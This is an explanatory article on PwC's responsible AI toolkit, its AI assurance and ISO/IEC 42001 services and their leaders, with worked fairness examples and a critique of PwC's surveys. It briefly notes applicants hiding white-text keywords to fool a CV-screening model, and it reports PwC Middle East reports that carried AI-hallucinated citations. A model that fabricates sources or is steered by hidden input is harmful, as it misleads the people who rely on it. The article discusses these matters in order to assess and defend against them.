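# PwC's responsible AI toolkit, its AI assurance services and the people who lead them

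## Who has led responsible AI at PwC

PwC (PricewaterhouseCoopers) is a worldwide network of firms that audit company accounts, advise on tax, law and deals, and sell consulting. It is one of the "Big Four" accounting networks, alongside Deloitte, EY and KPMG. In November 2025 it had more than 360,000 people in 136 countries, according to PwC's *Driving value through Responsible AI* (2025). Since the late 2010s PwC has also sold help with "responsible AI", its term for its practices for managing the risks of building and using AI. It published a Responsible AI toolkit for client organisations in July 2019, and in June 2025 it launched Assurance for AI, a service that includes independent reports on clients' AI systems.

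### A network of separate firms

A client who hires PwC hires a member firm, such as PwC US or PwC UK. Each member firm is a separate legal entity, partly because many countries require accounting firms to be locally owned. PwC says the central company, PricewaterhouseCoopers International Limited, coordinates the member firms on strategy, brand, risk and quality. It does no accounting and serves no clients. The firms share a name and methods and agree to common policies, but none can bind another, and each is liable only for its own acts. A PwC leadership team still sets strategy and standards for the whole network, and senior partners of some of the largest firms agree on its direction.

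Responsible AI at PwC therefore has no single head. Someone with "global" in their title can develop methods for other firms to use, but does not run a worldwide company.

PwC's AI leaders also differ in whether they do advisory or assurance work. Advisory work means helping a client design, build or improve something for its own use. For example, a bank might hire PwC to design a test for bias in its lending model. Assurance is an independent practitioner's conclusion, based on evidence and stated criteria, that other people can rely on. Those people might be the bank's regulator or customers, who usually can't inspect the model themselves. They need an examiner who has no interest in the model and had no part in making it, so a firm that designed the bias test is poorly placed to tell them that the test works.

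In *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, Hasan, Brown and colleagues similarly distinguished "second-party" assessments from third-party audits. They considered second-party assessments the main way to analyse the social impact of AI systems at the time, partly because regulation was unsettled.

In practice, assurance can be hard to separate from advice. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes trials of an assurance framework on two real AI systems and interviews with experts about it. It concludes that where resources are short, assurance might be most valuable early in a system's life. But findings at that stage can still change the design, which brings the examiner close to giving advice.

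### Anand Rao

Anand Rao, the public face of the 2019 toolkit, was an AI researcher before he joined PwC. He earned a doctorate in AI at the University of Sydney in 1988 and became chief research scientist of the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, where he worked until 1997. He joined the consultancy Diamond in 2001 and PwC in 2010, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Anand Rao*.

Anand Rao's best-known research concerns the belief-desire-intention design for software agents, in which a program separately records the information it treats as true (beliefs), the outcomes it could pursue (desires) and the plans it has committed to (intentions). The program normally keeps to a plan until the plan succeeds, becomes impossible or is no longer needed, so it does not have to replan from scratch whenever something changes. In 2007, the field's professional organisation, Autonomous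 Agents & Multi-Agent Systems, gave Rao its award for the most influential paper of the decade for this work, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Anand Rao*.

Rao was PwC's global AI leader and a partner in its Advisory practice, according to the OECD's profile *Anand Rao*. He presented the toolkit in July 2019 at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, China, and explained the thinking behind it in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*. By his count, organisations had by then issued more than 72 sets of AI ethics guidelines. PwC had used AI to analyse them and identify what companies could put into practice.

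His main example was a model for approving mortgages. An applicant's zip code may be useful for prediction, but zip codes often correlate with ethnicity. Rao said using such a variable was legally acceptable but not ethically acceptable. This understated the legal risk to lenders, because under US fair-lending law at the time, a neutral-looking variable could still expose a bank to a discrimination claim if it excluded an ethnic group. Rao said PwC's role was to run the analysis and show the client which variables were questionable. "We don't say what is right and what is wrong," he said. The client had to decide whether to use the variable, weigh the cost, and be ready to justify the choice to a regulator.

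Rao described a similar trade-off over explainability. A deep learning model may give better results than a simpler one, but a bank that uses it may be unable to tell a rejected applicant why. He left that choice to the company too. He advised companies to start small, find out how much AI they already use, and update existing risk processes before spending millions on new ones.

Rao had left PwC by 6 February 2024, when the insurance software company Roots Automation (2024) announced that he was joining its board and described him as a Carnegie Mellon professor who had held leadership positions at PwC. In March, Analytics Vidhya's *In Conversation with Anand Rao* (2024) introduced him as PwC's former global AI lead and advertised a discussion of his return to academia. He probably made the move in 2023, but Carnegie Mellon's profile doesn't give the year.

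He made his clearest public statement on regulation after he left PwC. In an InformationWeek article that ExpertFile's *Anand Rao* dates to 29 April 2024, he argued that government regulation would eventually be necessary to control the abuse of AI, and compared AI without government oversight to a car speeding down a road with no brakes or steering wheel. In the 2019 interview, he had treated regulators as people a company should be ready to answer to, but had not called for new rules. This difference is not good evidence that he changed his mind, because the 2019 questions were about what companies should do and the 2024 article was about whether governments should regulate at all.

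### Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld

Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld, a data scientist, worked with Rao and has stayed at PwC. Her 2025 Advertising Week biography, *Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld*, credits her with leading PwC's responsible AI research and development worldwide since 2018. She was not yet senior when she began. *What is fair when it comes to AI bias?*, an article she and Rao wrote for strategy+business in about 2019, lists her as a manager in PwC's Artificial Intelligence Accelerator and Rao as a principal.

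In the article, published in PwC's own magazine, Rao and Golbin Blumenfeld argue that people who call an algorithm biased often confuse bias with fairness. They define bias as favouring or disfavouring a group, often because of skewed data. Fairness, they write, is a social idea with at least 20 mathematical definitions, and choosing one violates some aspect of the others. They conclude that no system can be fair in every sense, so business leaders and data scientists should choose a definition together before the system is built.

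Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a credit card, and 80 of the women and 50 of the men would repay. A model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, for women and men alike, so it is fair in the sense that its error rates are equal. It approves 76 women, of whom 72 repay, and 55 men, of whom 45 repay. Approval is therefore a less reliable sign of repayment for men, since about 82% of the approved men repay, compared with 95% of the approved women. The bank could close that gap by setting a stricter bar for men, but it would then turn away a larger share of creditworthy men than of creditworthy women.

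The article's central claim is therefore right, but stated too broadly. Some definitions of fairness are compatible, and this particular conflict disappears if men and women repay at the same rate or if the model predicts perfectly. Rao and Golbin Blumenfeld leave the choice of definition to the company's leaders, who they say should identify the people affected and be able to explain the system to them. They do not suggest giving those people a say in the choice.

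She and 15 others, most of them from universities and technology companies, wrote *Human-Centered Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Tahaei, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023). It is a proposal for a 75-minute discussion session at CHI, a conference on how people use computers, and reports no new experiment. The case for the session is that research on the subject is growing while people disagree about what matters. In one earlier survey it cites, a representative sample of Americans was more likely to value safety, privacy and performance, whereas AI practitioners were more likely to put fairness, dignity and inclusiveness first. This complicates the advice in the 2019 article, because a definition of fairness that suits a company's staff may not match what the public cares about most.

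More recently, Golbin Blumenfeld argued in *Algorithmic impact assessments* for structured reviews of the harm an AI system could do. She points to racial bias in facial recognition and to targeted advertisements that violate civil rights law as signs that companies' governance has not kept up with their use of AI.

She has moved from PwC's advisory side to its assurance side. IAPP's *Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld*, a speaker biography from an association of privacy professionals, lists her as a director in the PwC Advisory Emerging Tech Lab. The World Economic Forum's *Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld* lists her as a director in Digital Assurance and Transparency, where she was a principal by 2025. She seems to have moved while still a director, though neither biography has a reliable date. She kept her research role throughout.

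### Jennifer Kosar

Jennifer Kosar is PwC's US AI Assurance Leader. In a November 2025 PwC interview, she welcomed a shift in ownership of AI governance within companies, away from committees and towards the IT, data and engineering teams that build the systems. She favours the "three lines of defense" model, which is common in risk management. Under this model, the teams that build and run a system are responsible for it day to day, a separate function reviews and governs their work, and auditors periodically assess the whole arrangement.

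There is a good argument for starting with the builders, who know the system best and can fix a problem before release. But they also have deadlines to meet, so the approach depends on whether the reviewers can stop a release, which Kosar does not discuss. PwC also has a commercial interest in the approach, because it offers help with building AI models, governance and training internal auditors.

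Kosar has also talked about using AI in PwC's own audits, as distinct from providing assurance over clients' AI. In August 2025 she told Business Insider that new recruits would soon supervise AI doing the routine tasks that juniors used to do. *PwC Trains Junior Accountants for Managerial Roles* (SightsIn Plus, 2025) quoted her as saying they would be "almost instantaneously becoming reviewers and supervisors". PwC was redesigning its training to match, and she expected juniors to be doing managers' work within three years.

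PwC also planned to cut US entry-level hiring by almost a third over three years, according to documents that Business Insider obtained and Fortune (2025) reported on. In 2026 Paul Griggs, the head of PwC US, confirmed that the firm was hiring fewer consultants and accountants and more data scientists, according to The Next Web's *PwC is hiring fewer consultants and accountants*. Kosar plans for juniors to check work they may never have learned to do by hand, so their new training matters a great deal. PwC has an incentive to describe the change as a promotion for juniors, and it is too early to know whether they will catch the AI's mistakes.

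### The other leaders

PwC's contact pages list most of the other people involved. The table draws on three pages: PwC's US page *Responsible AI*, as of February 2026; PwC's global page, as of December 2024; and PwC UK's *PwC's Responsible AI*, which is undated and may be several years old.

| Person | Post | Latest record |
|---|---|---|
| Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld | Principal, Responsible AI, PwC US | Golbin Blumenfeld, May 2026 |
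| Jennifer Kosar | AI Assurance Leader, PwC US | PwC, February 2026 |
| Rohan Sen | Principal, Data Risk and Responsible AI, PwC US | PwC, February 2026 |
| Hendrik Reese | Partner, PwC Germany | PwC, December 2024 |
| Chris Oxborough | Lead for Responsible AI and Cloud Leader for Risk, PwC UK | PwC, December 2024 |
| Sean Joyce | Global Cybersecurity and Privacy Leader; Risk Services leader, PwC US | PwC, December 2024 |
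| Sudipta Ghosh | Data & Analytics Leader, PwC India | PwC, December 2024 |
| Maria Axente | Head of AI Public Policy and Ethics, PwC UK | PwC UK, undated |
| Euan Cameron | AI and Emerging Technology Leader, PwC UK | PwC UK, undated |

None of these contact pages lists Leigh Bates, who has worked on AI risk for PwC UK and the wider network, or Brenda Vethanayagam of PwC Canada.

Old titles can stay online long after people change jobs. The OECD's profile of Rao, for example, still lists a PwC partnership. The 2026 entries are reasonable evidence of who holds those posts in late 2026, the December 2024 entries are weak evidence, and the undated ones are useful only as history.

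PwC has also appointed chief AI officers, whose job is broader than responsible AI. PwC US appointed its first, Dan Priest, in July 2024. Priest had led work on cloud and digital transformation strategy. He told HR Brew's *Technically HR* that the role was "decidedly client- and market-focused" and covered assurance, tax and advisory. PwC's podcast page *Generative AI* (2023) lists Joe Atkinson as global chief AI officer, though PwC may have added that title after the episode came out. The newest appointee is Jeremy Bassinder, who became PwC UK's chief AI officer in September 2026, as Umesh reported in *PwC UK picks Jeremy Bassinder as chief AI officer* (2026). Bassinder came from IBM, where he ran generative AI consulting for the UK and Ireland. His new job includes helping clients build the skills to adopt AI responsibly.

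### From AI scientists to assurance partners?

These careers can be read as a shift in control of responsible AI from AI scientists in consulting to partners in assurance. A fair amount of evidence from the US supports this reading. Rao, a researcher in the Advisory practice, left. Golbin Blumenfeld moved from an advisory laboratory to an assurance team. Kosar, whose title is in assurance, is now the main public voice on the subject. Shawn Panson, the third contact on the US page, led PwC's practice for private companies for ten years and has since become Assurance Transformation Leader, according to PwC.

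But Kosar did not take over Rao's job. Rao was responsible for AI across the network, and his nearest equivalents today are the chief AI officers. Priest and Bassinder both came from consulting, and Bassinder was appointed after all the moves towards assurance. Golbin Blumenfeld changed departments but is still a data scientist doing the same research as before. The UK evidence does not fit a shift to assurance well either, because Oxborough combined responsible AI with a post in risk. In 2019, Rao was already explaining the firm's caution about AI by calling PwC "an audit firm".

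The evidence is stronger for PwC US, where assurance is now largely responsible for checking AI systems and their governance, while people from consulting and technology lead the broader push to get clients using AI. For the other member firms, there is too little dated evidence to show a trend.

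## What the Responsible AI toolkit contains and how it is used

The toolkit that Rao presented in 2019 is a collection of written frameworks, questionnaires, software and advice, which PwC's consultants adapt to each client. PwC's *A practical guide to Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a short public guide from the same year, divides the work into five areas called dimensions. The table pairs each dimension with a question that PwC UK asks clients, slightly reworded.

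| Dimension | Question | Work involved |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who is accountable for the system? | Assigning responsibility, setting controls and tracking performance |
| Ethics and regulation | Is it legal and ethical? | Turning general principles into guidelines for staff, and following new rules |
| Interpretability and explainability | How did it reach that decision? | Giving explanations that suit regulators, data scientists, managers or customers |
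| Robustness and security | Will it behave as intended? | Finding weaknesses, resisting attacks and keeping people safe |
| Bias and fairness | Is it unbiased and fair? | Choosing a definition of fairness and testing the system against it |

PwC treats governance as the foundation for the other four and divides it into six stages. In the strategy stage, a company sets internal policies and checks which regulations apply. In planning, it decides which AI projects to run and how to oversee them. The third stage covers the company's "ecosystem", which includes the vendors it buys from. The last three stages are development, deployment, and operation and monitoring.

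The process is meant to repeat, because an AI system can get worse after release even if nobody changes it. A model that learned from last year's job applications may misjudge this year's. PwC wrote in 2019 that governance teams had previously dealt only with static processes. The advice to keep checking is sound but was less new than PwC's account suggests, since US bank regulators had told banks in 2011 to keep monitoring the models they used.

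### The four kinds of content

PwC sorts the toolkit's contents into frameworks, assessments, technology and people. The frameworks include an Ethical AI Framework, a method for working out what a general principle requires of a particular system. PwC believed that few people would dispute the principles in the many guidelines Rao had counted, but that businesses struggled to apply them. A recruiter told to "be transparent", for instance, still has to work out what to write to a rejected applicant.

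The assessments are questionnaires that compare what a business expects of its AI with how it currently performs. The technology includes software that checks a model's outputs against several definitions of bias. Users can then see how much money or accuracy they would lose by using a fairer model. The "people" part is less substantial and recommends how much to involve each group with a stake in the system, such as the managers paying for it, the data scientists and the consumers.

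Anyone can read the guide, and PwC offered a free online version of its diagnostic questionnaire. But the guide only describes the software and the Ethical AI Framework, without giving the tests, thresholds or code. Outsiders can therefore see which problems PwC thinks a client should look for, but can't check how well its tools find them. IBM, by contrast, released the code for its bias-testing toolkit, AI Fairness 360, in 2018.

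### Choosing a definition of fairness

In a hypothetical example that is not from PwC, a company uses a model to screen CVs, and 500 people apply from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified applicants | 320 | 220 |
| Qualified people on the shortlist | 288 | 198 |
| Unqualified people on the shortlist | 12 | 12 |
| Share of all applicants on the shortlist | 60% | 42% |
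| Share of qualified applicants on the shortlist | 90% | 90% |

The model fails if fairness means that both groups should have the same chance of reaching the shortlist, because group B's rate is only 0.70 times group A's. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination in hiring. The model does meet another definition of fairness, since qualified people have exactly the same chance whichever group they belong to.

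The company can't satisfy both definitions without shortlisting unqualified people or rejecting more qualified ones. To shortlist 60% of group B, it would need 300 people, but only 220 are qualified, so it would have to shortlist at least 80 who aren't. To cut group A's rate to 42%, it would have to reject at least 110 qualified people from that group, compared with 32 now. PwC's software can calculate these effects but can't determine which are acceptable, so the toolkit leaves the choice of definition to the client, who is asked to communicate it clearly.

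If the company used past managers' ratings to decide who was qualified, and those managers underrated people in group B, then more than 220 of them may be qualified and the equal 90% rates are misleading. The shortlisting rates don't depend on anyone's judgement of merit, so a company that doubts its own records has good reason to take the 0.70 ratio seriously, even if it has chosen the other definition.

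The same model raises questions under the other four dimensions:

- Governance: the company needs to name someone who can withdraw the model, and decide how often to recalculate the figures above.
- Ethics and regulation: lawyers need to check whether the gap in shortlisting rates is lawful where the company hires. Managers also need to decide whether they would defend it if it were.
- Interpretability and explainability: a rejected applicant needs a reason in plain words, while a data scientist needs to know which parts of a CV moved the score.
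- Robustness and security: applicants might hide keywords in white text to fool the model, so the company should test for this before release.

### What PwC added later

By December 2024 PwC was offering clients a standard "AI risk taxonomy", a shared list of the ways an AI system can go wrong. It also listed privacy among its areas of expertise and described its services in four phases: assessing a client's existing models and processes, building new ones, validating them and putting them into wider use, and evaluating and monitoring the results. The last phase can include training the client's internal auditors.

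An undated PwC UK page groups AI risks into six classes: performance, security, control, economic, societal and ethical. They range from ordinary errors and privacy breaches to job losses, autonomous weapons and AI "going rogue". The list is much broader than what the toolkit can address. For example, a company can test its CV model for bias, but a questionnaire won't help it much with the concentration of power in a few technology firms.

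PwC designed the 2019 toolkit largely around models that make predictions or decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Generative AI, which produces text or images, and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, need additional controls. If the CV model became an agent that also emailed applicants and booked interviews, the company would have to limit which files it could open and which messages it could send without approval. In 2025 PwC advised companies to build testing, activity tracking and limits on data access into agents from the start, and to replace occasional reviews with continuous oversight.

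PwC UK worked with one of the country's largest utility companies on a framework that sorts AI uses into risk tiers, so that riskier uses get stricter controls. PwC says this gave the company's teams the confidence to innovate faster. It also says it provided "independent assurance" on the framework. That may have been useful advice, but PwC had helped to develop the framework it was reviewing.

PwC also cites awards, including a place in Fast Company's 2020 World Changing Ideas for the toolkit. Such awards don't necessarily show that clients' systems became fairer or safer, and PwC's awards page gives no measured results from clients.

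### What the surveys measure

PwC's surveys are its main public evidence that companies need responsible AI and benefit from it. The first survey used the toolkit's diagnostic, which about 250 executives completed in May and June 2019. According to PwC's *Leaders Need to Take Responsibility for, and Action on, Responsible AI Practices* (2019), only 25% said they would prioritise the ethical implications of an AI system before implementing it. One in five had clearly defined processes for identifying AI risks, and 56% said they would find it hard to explain the cause if their AI did something wrong. Among those using AI at scale, 39% were only "somewhat" sure they knew how to stop it.

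These answers suggest that many early users of AI had weak controls, but the percentages may not apply to businesses generally. People who chose to complete a responsible AI questionnaire may have been more interested in the subject, or more worried about it, than most. The diagnostic also served as marketing, since an executive who found a gap could hire PwC to close it.

The 2025 survey covered 310 US business leaders at director level or above and ran from 26 September to 2 October. PwC's April 2024 survey was larger, with 1,001 US executives according to Tech Brew (2024). The headline result in 2025 was that 58% said responsible AI improves returns on investment and efficiency. But PwC had asked respondents what they thought were the "biggest benefits organizations can gain" from it, so they could choose "improved return on AI investment" even if their own company had seen no improvement.

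PwC nonetheless wrote that companies investing in responsible AI "are realizing measurable returns". Kosar said more cautiously that it "can enhance" returns, but she also said executives were already seeing business results. The question does not support that. To measure an effect, PwC would need to compare returns or failures at similar companies with and without these practices, or at the same companies before and after they adopted them.

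The finding about obstacles is better evidence, because PwC asked respondents about their own organisations. Half said it was difficult to turn principles into everyday processes, making this the most commonly named barrier. PwC sells help with this problem, but the finding fits what people said in 2019 about informal or missing procedures.

PwC also grouped companies by how advanced their responsible AI work was. In the most advanced group, 78% said they were very effective at defining and communicating their responsible AI priorities, compared with 35% of those still building up training and guidance. Respondents reported both their company's stage and its effectiveness, so a confident executive could inflate both. The less advanced group had only 65 respondents.

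A 2026 edition covers Ireland. Irish respondents saw responsible AI mainly as protection. In PwC Ireland's *Responsible AI practices are still in their infancy in Ireland* (2026), 67% chose lower regulatory risk as a benefit, against 39% in the US, and 44% chose better returns, against 58% in the US. Irish respondents were also much more likely than US respondents to struggle to put principles into practice (77% against 50%). For AI agents, more of them cited human oversight (72% against 52%), but fewer cited evaluation and testing (37% against 52%).

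The Irish results need more caution than the US ones. PwC gives no sample size, but all of the main percentages match whole numbers of people out of 57, and nearly all match whole numbers out of 43. That would be unlikely in a large survey, so there were probably only a few dozen respondents. With so few people, a 15-point gap between the countries could easily be chance, although the largest gaps are less likely to be.

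PwC Ireland also cites a worldwide PwC study in which "AI leaders" were 1.7 times as likely to have a responsible AI framework. This is closer to evidence of a benefit than an opinion poll is, but it doesn't show whether the framework or the success with AI came first. Companies that do well with AI may have more money to spend on governing it. A company can also call responsible AI a priority without having organised itself to deliver it. In Canada, 72% of organisations named it a top priority, while 36% had no dedicated governance function, according to PwC Canada's *Canadian organizations facing critical readiness gap in trusted AI adoption* (2026).

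### The three lines of defence

The shift towards technical teams that Kosar welcomes appears in the 2025 US survey, where 56% of respondents said that IT, engineering, data or AI teams led their responsible AI work. Part of PwC's argument for the shift is that a committee that has to approve every AI system becomes a bottleneck.

The CV model shows how Kosar's three lines would divide the work. The data scientists would calculate the shortlisting rates and fix problems before release. A risk or compliance team would check their figures, question the choice of fairness definition and, if necessary, block the launch. Internal auditors would later check whether the reviewers had really examined the model, whether anyone had acted on their objections, and whether the monthly figures existed.

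This works only if the reviewers know which systems exist. Kosar said in 2025 that just half of companies had effectively dealt with the "most basic step" of listing and tracking their uses of AI. If the recruitment department bought the CV model from a supplier and told nobody, the reviewers and the auditors could both miss it.

PwC's emphasis on technical teams has another weakness. In most versions of the model, the first line includes the business unit that uses a system and takes the risk. Here that would be the recruiters, who know better than the engineers what makes an applicant qualified. None of PwC's Irish respondents named a business unit as the main owner of responsible AI, and PwC Ireland treated this as a shortcoming.

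### PwC as its own client

PwC US calls itself "client zero", meaning that it tries AI across its own business first to learn how to serve clients. PwC says it does this responsibly. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that four publications by PwC Middle East, a separate member firm, contained false or unsupported references. PwC had published the four reports, including a guide to AI agents, to attract consulting work. According to *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026), GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented citations, found the errors, and the Financial Times verified them.

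The worst was *Transforming Governance*, a 2025 report promoting a PwC product called Citizen Pulse. It claimed that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the US and Australia were using the product. None of the cited sources supported this, according to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*. Another report cited a study of air quality in Riyadh that does not appear in the journal named. A third said China had 13 million public charging points for electric vehicles, but the cited publication gives 3.58 million.

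GPTZero has a product to sell, and its estimate of an 84% chance that *Transforming Governance* is entirely AI-generated is hard to check. Anyone can look up the bad references, however. Only four citations, in three of the four reports, met GPTZero's strict definition of an AI-made fake, but all four reports contained claims that their sources did not support. One web address still contained a ChatGPT tag, which is good evidence that someone used ChatGPT to find a source, but not that ChatGPT wrote the report. GPTZero found the reports with an automated search for bad citations, so these reports don't show how common such errors are in PwC's work.

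PwC Middle East said it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations", according to International Accounting Bulletin. EY and KPMG had withdrawn reports after similar findings. New citations may be enough where a statement is true and only its footnote is wrong, but they can't fix the Citizen Pulse claims unless those governments used the product. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* also quotes PwC as saying that, consistent with its approach to responsible AI, it had quality control processes that it expected all its people to follow.

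PwC did not explain how the errors got in, according to The Decoder's *PwC has allegedly published AI-generated reports containing false or fabricated sources*, which also questioned whether AI was the real problem. AI was probably only part of the problem. Some of the mistakes, such as a duplicated paragraph, look human, and an editor who opened the links would have caught many of the others. But PwC's governance advice is meant to catch AI's mistakes before release. The episode doesn't disprove PwC US's claim about itself, but it shows that a policy shared across the network is weak evidence of what each member firm does.

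Errors in an audit could do more damage than errors in a marketing report, and PwC describes stricter controls for its audit work. Its audit tools include Evidence Match, which compares information in two records, such as a client's accounts and the documents behind them. Shawn Panson of PwC US described the safeguards to an advisory group of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, in April 2026. PwC builds its own agents, controls the data that goes into them and runs many pilots before release, according to CFO Brew's *How AI is reshaping the audit*. A monitoring tool measures the agents' performance daily and lets staff look up what an agent did at any point. Panson said PwC was seeing fewer hallucinations and that it tells the PCAOB when it uses AI in an audit. PwC's *Experience beyond numbers* adds that the firm's professionals direct, supervise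 and review the work.

These controls are sensible and much more specific than PwC's statement about the Middle East reports, but it is unclear whether they make audits better. CFO Brew's *A look at PwC's 'next generation' audit* (2025) reports Kosar's view that accuracy matters for tools with a yes-or-no answer, but that for many others the bigger test is whether they help staff and save time. A tool could pass that test and still lead a hurried auditor to miss a problem.

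Regulators have not filled this gap. In June 2025 the UK's Financial Reporting Council found that six large firms, including PwC, were using AI in audits without formally measuring its effect on audit quality, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025). In the US, PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis said at the April 2026 meeting that the regulator had "just started thinking about" training its inspectors on AI and that "the firms are ahead of us."

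## What PwC's AI assurance reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates establish

PwC examines other organisations' AI and sells two main products that outsiders can rely on. An assurance report gives an accountant's conclusion about an AI system, usually about its controls, the procedures meant to prevent or detect problems. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate confirms that an organisation's AI governance meets an international standard. Holding both does not guarantee that a company's models are unbiased or reliable.

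### Assurance for AI

PwC (2025) launched Assurance for AI in the US on 3 June. PwC Canada (2025) followed on 17 June, PwC Australia (2025) on 18 June, PwC UK (2025) on 22 July and PwC CEE (2025), which covers Central and Eastern Europe, on 10 November. PwC Middle East offers it too, according to PwC's *Assurance for AI*.

PwC describes its AI assurance service as independent assurance "and other related services", so a client can buy it without receiving an assurance report. The client might instead buy a readiness assessment, to look for gaps before a formal examination, or a comparison of its procedures with leading practice.

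PwC UK separates assurance from advisory services most clearly. Its formal assurance covers a client's "relevant controls surrounding AI systems", but it lists testing models for accuracy, fairness, explainability and robustness under advisory services. The most direct checks of a model's behaviour therefore fall outside the formal assurance. PwC UK was already doing such checks before the launch. Marc Bena, its chief technology officer for audit, told the Financial Times that the firm checked whether clients' chatbots answered accurately and looked for bias (Kissin, 2025, *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products*).

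PwC US calls its formal product the AI Risk Report. According to PwC's *AI assurance services*, it can cover governance, risk management, security, privacy, and how a client develops and deploys its models. A software company might show the report to business customers, or a board might want it before answering a regulator's questions. PwC says the reports give "clear evidence" that AI systems are designed, deployed and managed to produce reliable outcomes, which a buyer could easily read as a promise about the outcomes themselves.

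Some clients may not need a separate AI report. Accountants already issue System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports on companies that run services for others. A SOC 2 report covers controls over areas such as security and privacy. PwC offers to help clients decide which report suits them. KPMG expects upcoming changes to the SOC 2 criteria to cover AI, which could make the choice harder.

PwC's launch announcements and service pages don't name any clients for the formal assurance or link to any finished reports. Some clients may still have bought it, since companies often share detailed control reports only with customers and other intended readers. But outsiders can't check how demanding PwC's examinations are or how often PwC finds problems.

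### How an assurance engagement works

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which sets the US standards for this work, and CPA Canada published a joint paper on AI assurance in 2025. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* summarises it. In a hypothetical example, a vendor sells CV-screening software and its customers want to know how it guards against bias. The engagement would have four main steps:

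1. The vendor's managers describe the system and its controls. One control is a quarterly bias test, in which the data team applies the 0.80 rule of thumb to the shortlisting rates of women and men. If the software fails, the team must tell the head of risk within five working days.
2. The vendor, or whoever commissions the report, chooses the criteria for judging the controls. One criterion might be that the vendor tests for bias at planned intervals and acts on failures. Criteria should be relevant, objective, measurable, complete and understandable.
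3. The practitioner, meaning the accountant responsible for the examination, tests the evidence. This can involve interviewing staff, inspecting records and repeating calculations, perhaps with a data scientist's help.
4. The practitioner issues a report with a conclusion, such as that the controls met the criteria throughout the year.

The managers may also evaluate their own controls before the practitioner does. In a "direct" engagement, only the practitioner evaluates them. Either way, the parties have to agree on what counts as part of the system. If the vendor built its software on another company's language model, for example, a report on the vendor's controls may include little about how that company trained the model.

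Readers should check whether a report gives reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the practitioner states an opinion directly, for example that the controls worked. Limited assurance involves less work, and the practitioner reports only that they found nothing to suggest that the controls had failed. US accountants call a reasonable assurance engagement an examination and a limited assurance engagement a review.

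An assurance report can cover controls on a single day or over a period, often six months or a year. According to Mondaq, a SOC 2 Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively. A single-day report on the CV software could confirm that the vendor had designed a quarterly test, but not that the vendor kept running it.

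PwC US and PwC Middle East work under the AICPA's standards. PwC UK refers to standards from bodies such as the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose general standard for assurance outside financial accounts is ISAE 3000. Both sets of standards allow either level of assurance. PwC doesn't specify publicly which level an AI Risk Report gives or what period it covers, so a customer has to look for both in the report.

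### What four bias tests can show

Suppose the report on the CV software covers a full year, and the practitioner finds these records:

| Quarter | Women's shortlisting rate divided by men's | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.91 | Recorded a pass |
| Second | 0.86 | Recorded a pass |
| Third | 0.77 | Told the head of risk after two days and corrected the model |
| Fourth | 0.84 | Recorded a pass |

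The practitioner can confirm that the team ran all four tests, calculated the ratios correctly and escalated the failure on time, so the control worked all year. But the model failed the vendor's own test in the third quarter, and customers may have used it for weeks before anyone noticed. Conversely, if the team had skipped the second test, the control would have failed even if the model was fair.

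A pass is also limited evidence of fairness. Software that shortlists 50% of men can shortlist as few as 40% of women and still pass. The test does not cover age or ethnicity, and a customer's applicants may differ from those in the vendor's sample. A pass can also result from chance. If the fourth test used 200 women and 200 men, with shortlisting rates of 42% and 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.68 to 1.04, so the true ratio could easily be below 0.80.

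A good practitioner would raise some of these problems when judging whether the vendor had designed the control well, and might ask for a bigger sample. The report would still help customers by showing that the vendor looks for bias and doesn't hide bad results. But an employer should also test the software on its own applicants.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the bodies that certify to it

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to govern AI. It requires the organisation to assess risks, consider how its systems affect people, oversee suppliers and keep improving. An auditor reviews the documents, checks that staff follow them and verifies that the organisation has corrected any problems. The certificate lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits, according to KPMG Switzerland's *ISO/IEC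 42001 Certification*.

No management standard can ensure that AI systems are "free from bias", though KPMG Switzerland also claims that this one does. A certified company has a process for finding and handling bias, but the process can miss it, and managers may decide to accept some of it.

The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) ran a trial of AI assessments before ISO/IEC 42001 came out. One part examined organisations' management systems and another examined individual AI products (Sartoretto, 2025, *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*). The SCC concluded that the standard is "intentionally general" and that riskier uses need additional, testable rules for their sector. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool, for instance, would need evidence of the tool's accuracy as well as the maker's certificate.

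PwC has two roles under the standard. PwC Canada certifies other organisations, and PwC Taiwan has obtained a certificate of its own.

PwC Canada launched its certification business on 10 February 2026 (PwC Canada, 2026). Its announcement at one point calls this "accreditation services", which is the wrong term. A certification body such as PwC Canada certifies that a client's management system meets the standard, while an accreditation body such as the SCC checks that certification bodies are competent and impartial. The requirements for certification bodies include ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard written for AI audits.

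The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) has accredited PwC Canada for ISO/IEC 42001, according to the firm's own *Certification and Verification Services*. The claim is plausible because a certificate of accreditation (Standards Council of Canada, 2024) shows that the firm could already certify information security systems in August 2024, before the SCC had accredited anyone for the AI standard. Clients can check the firm's current accreditation in the SCC's public directory.

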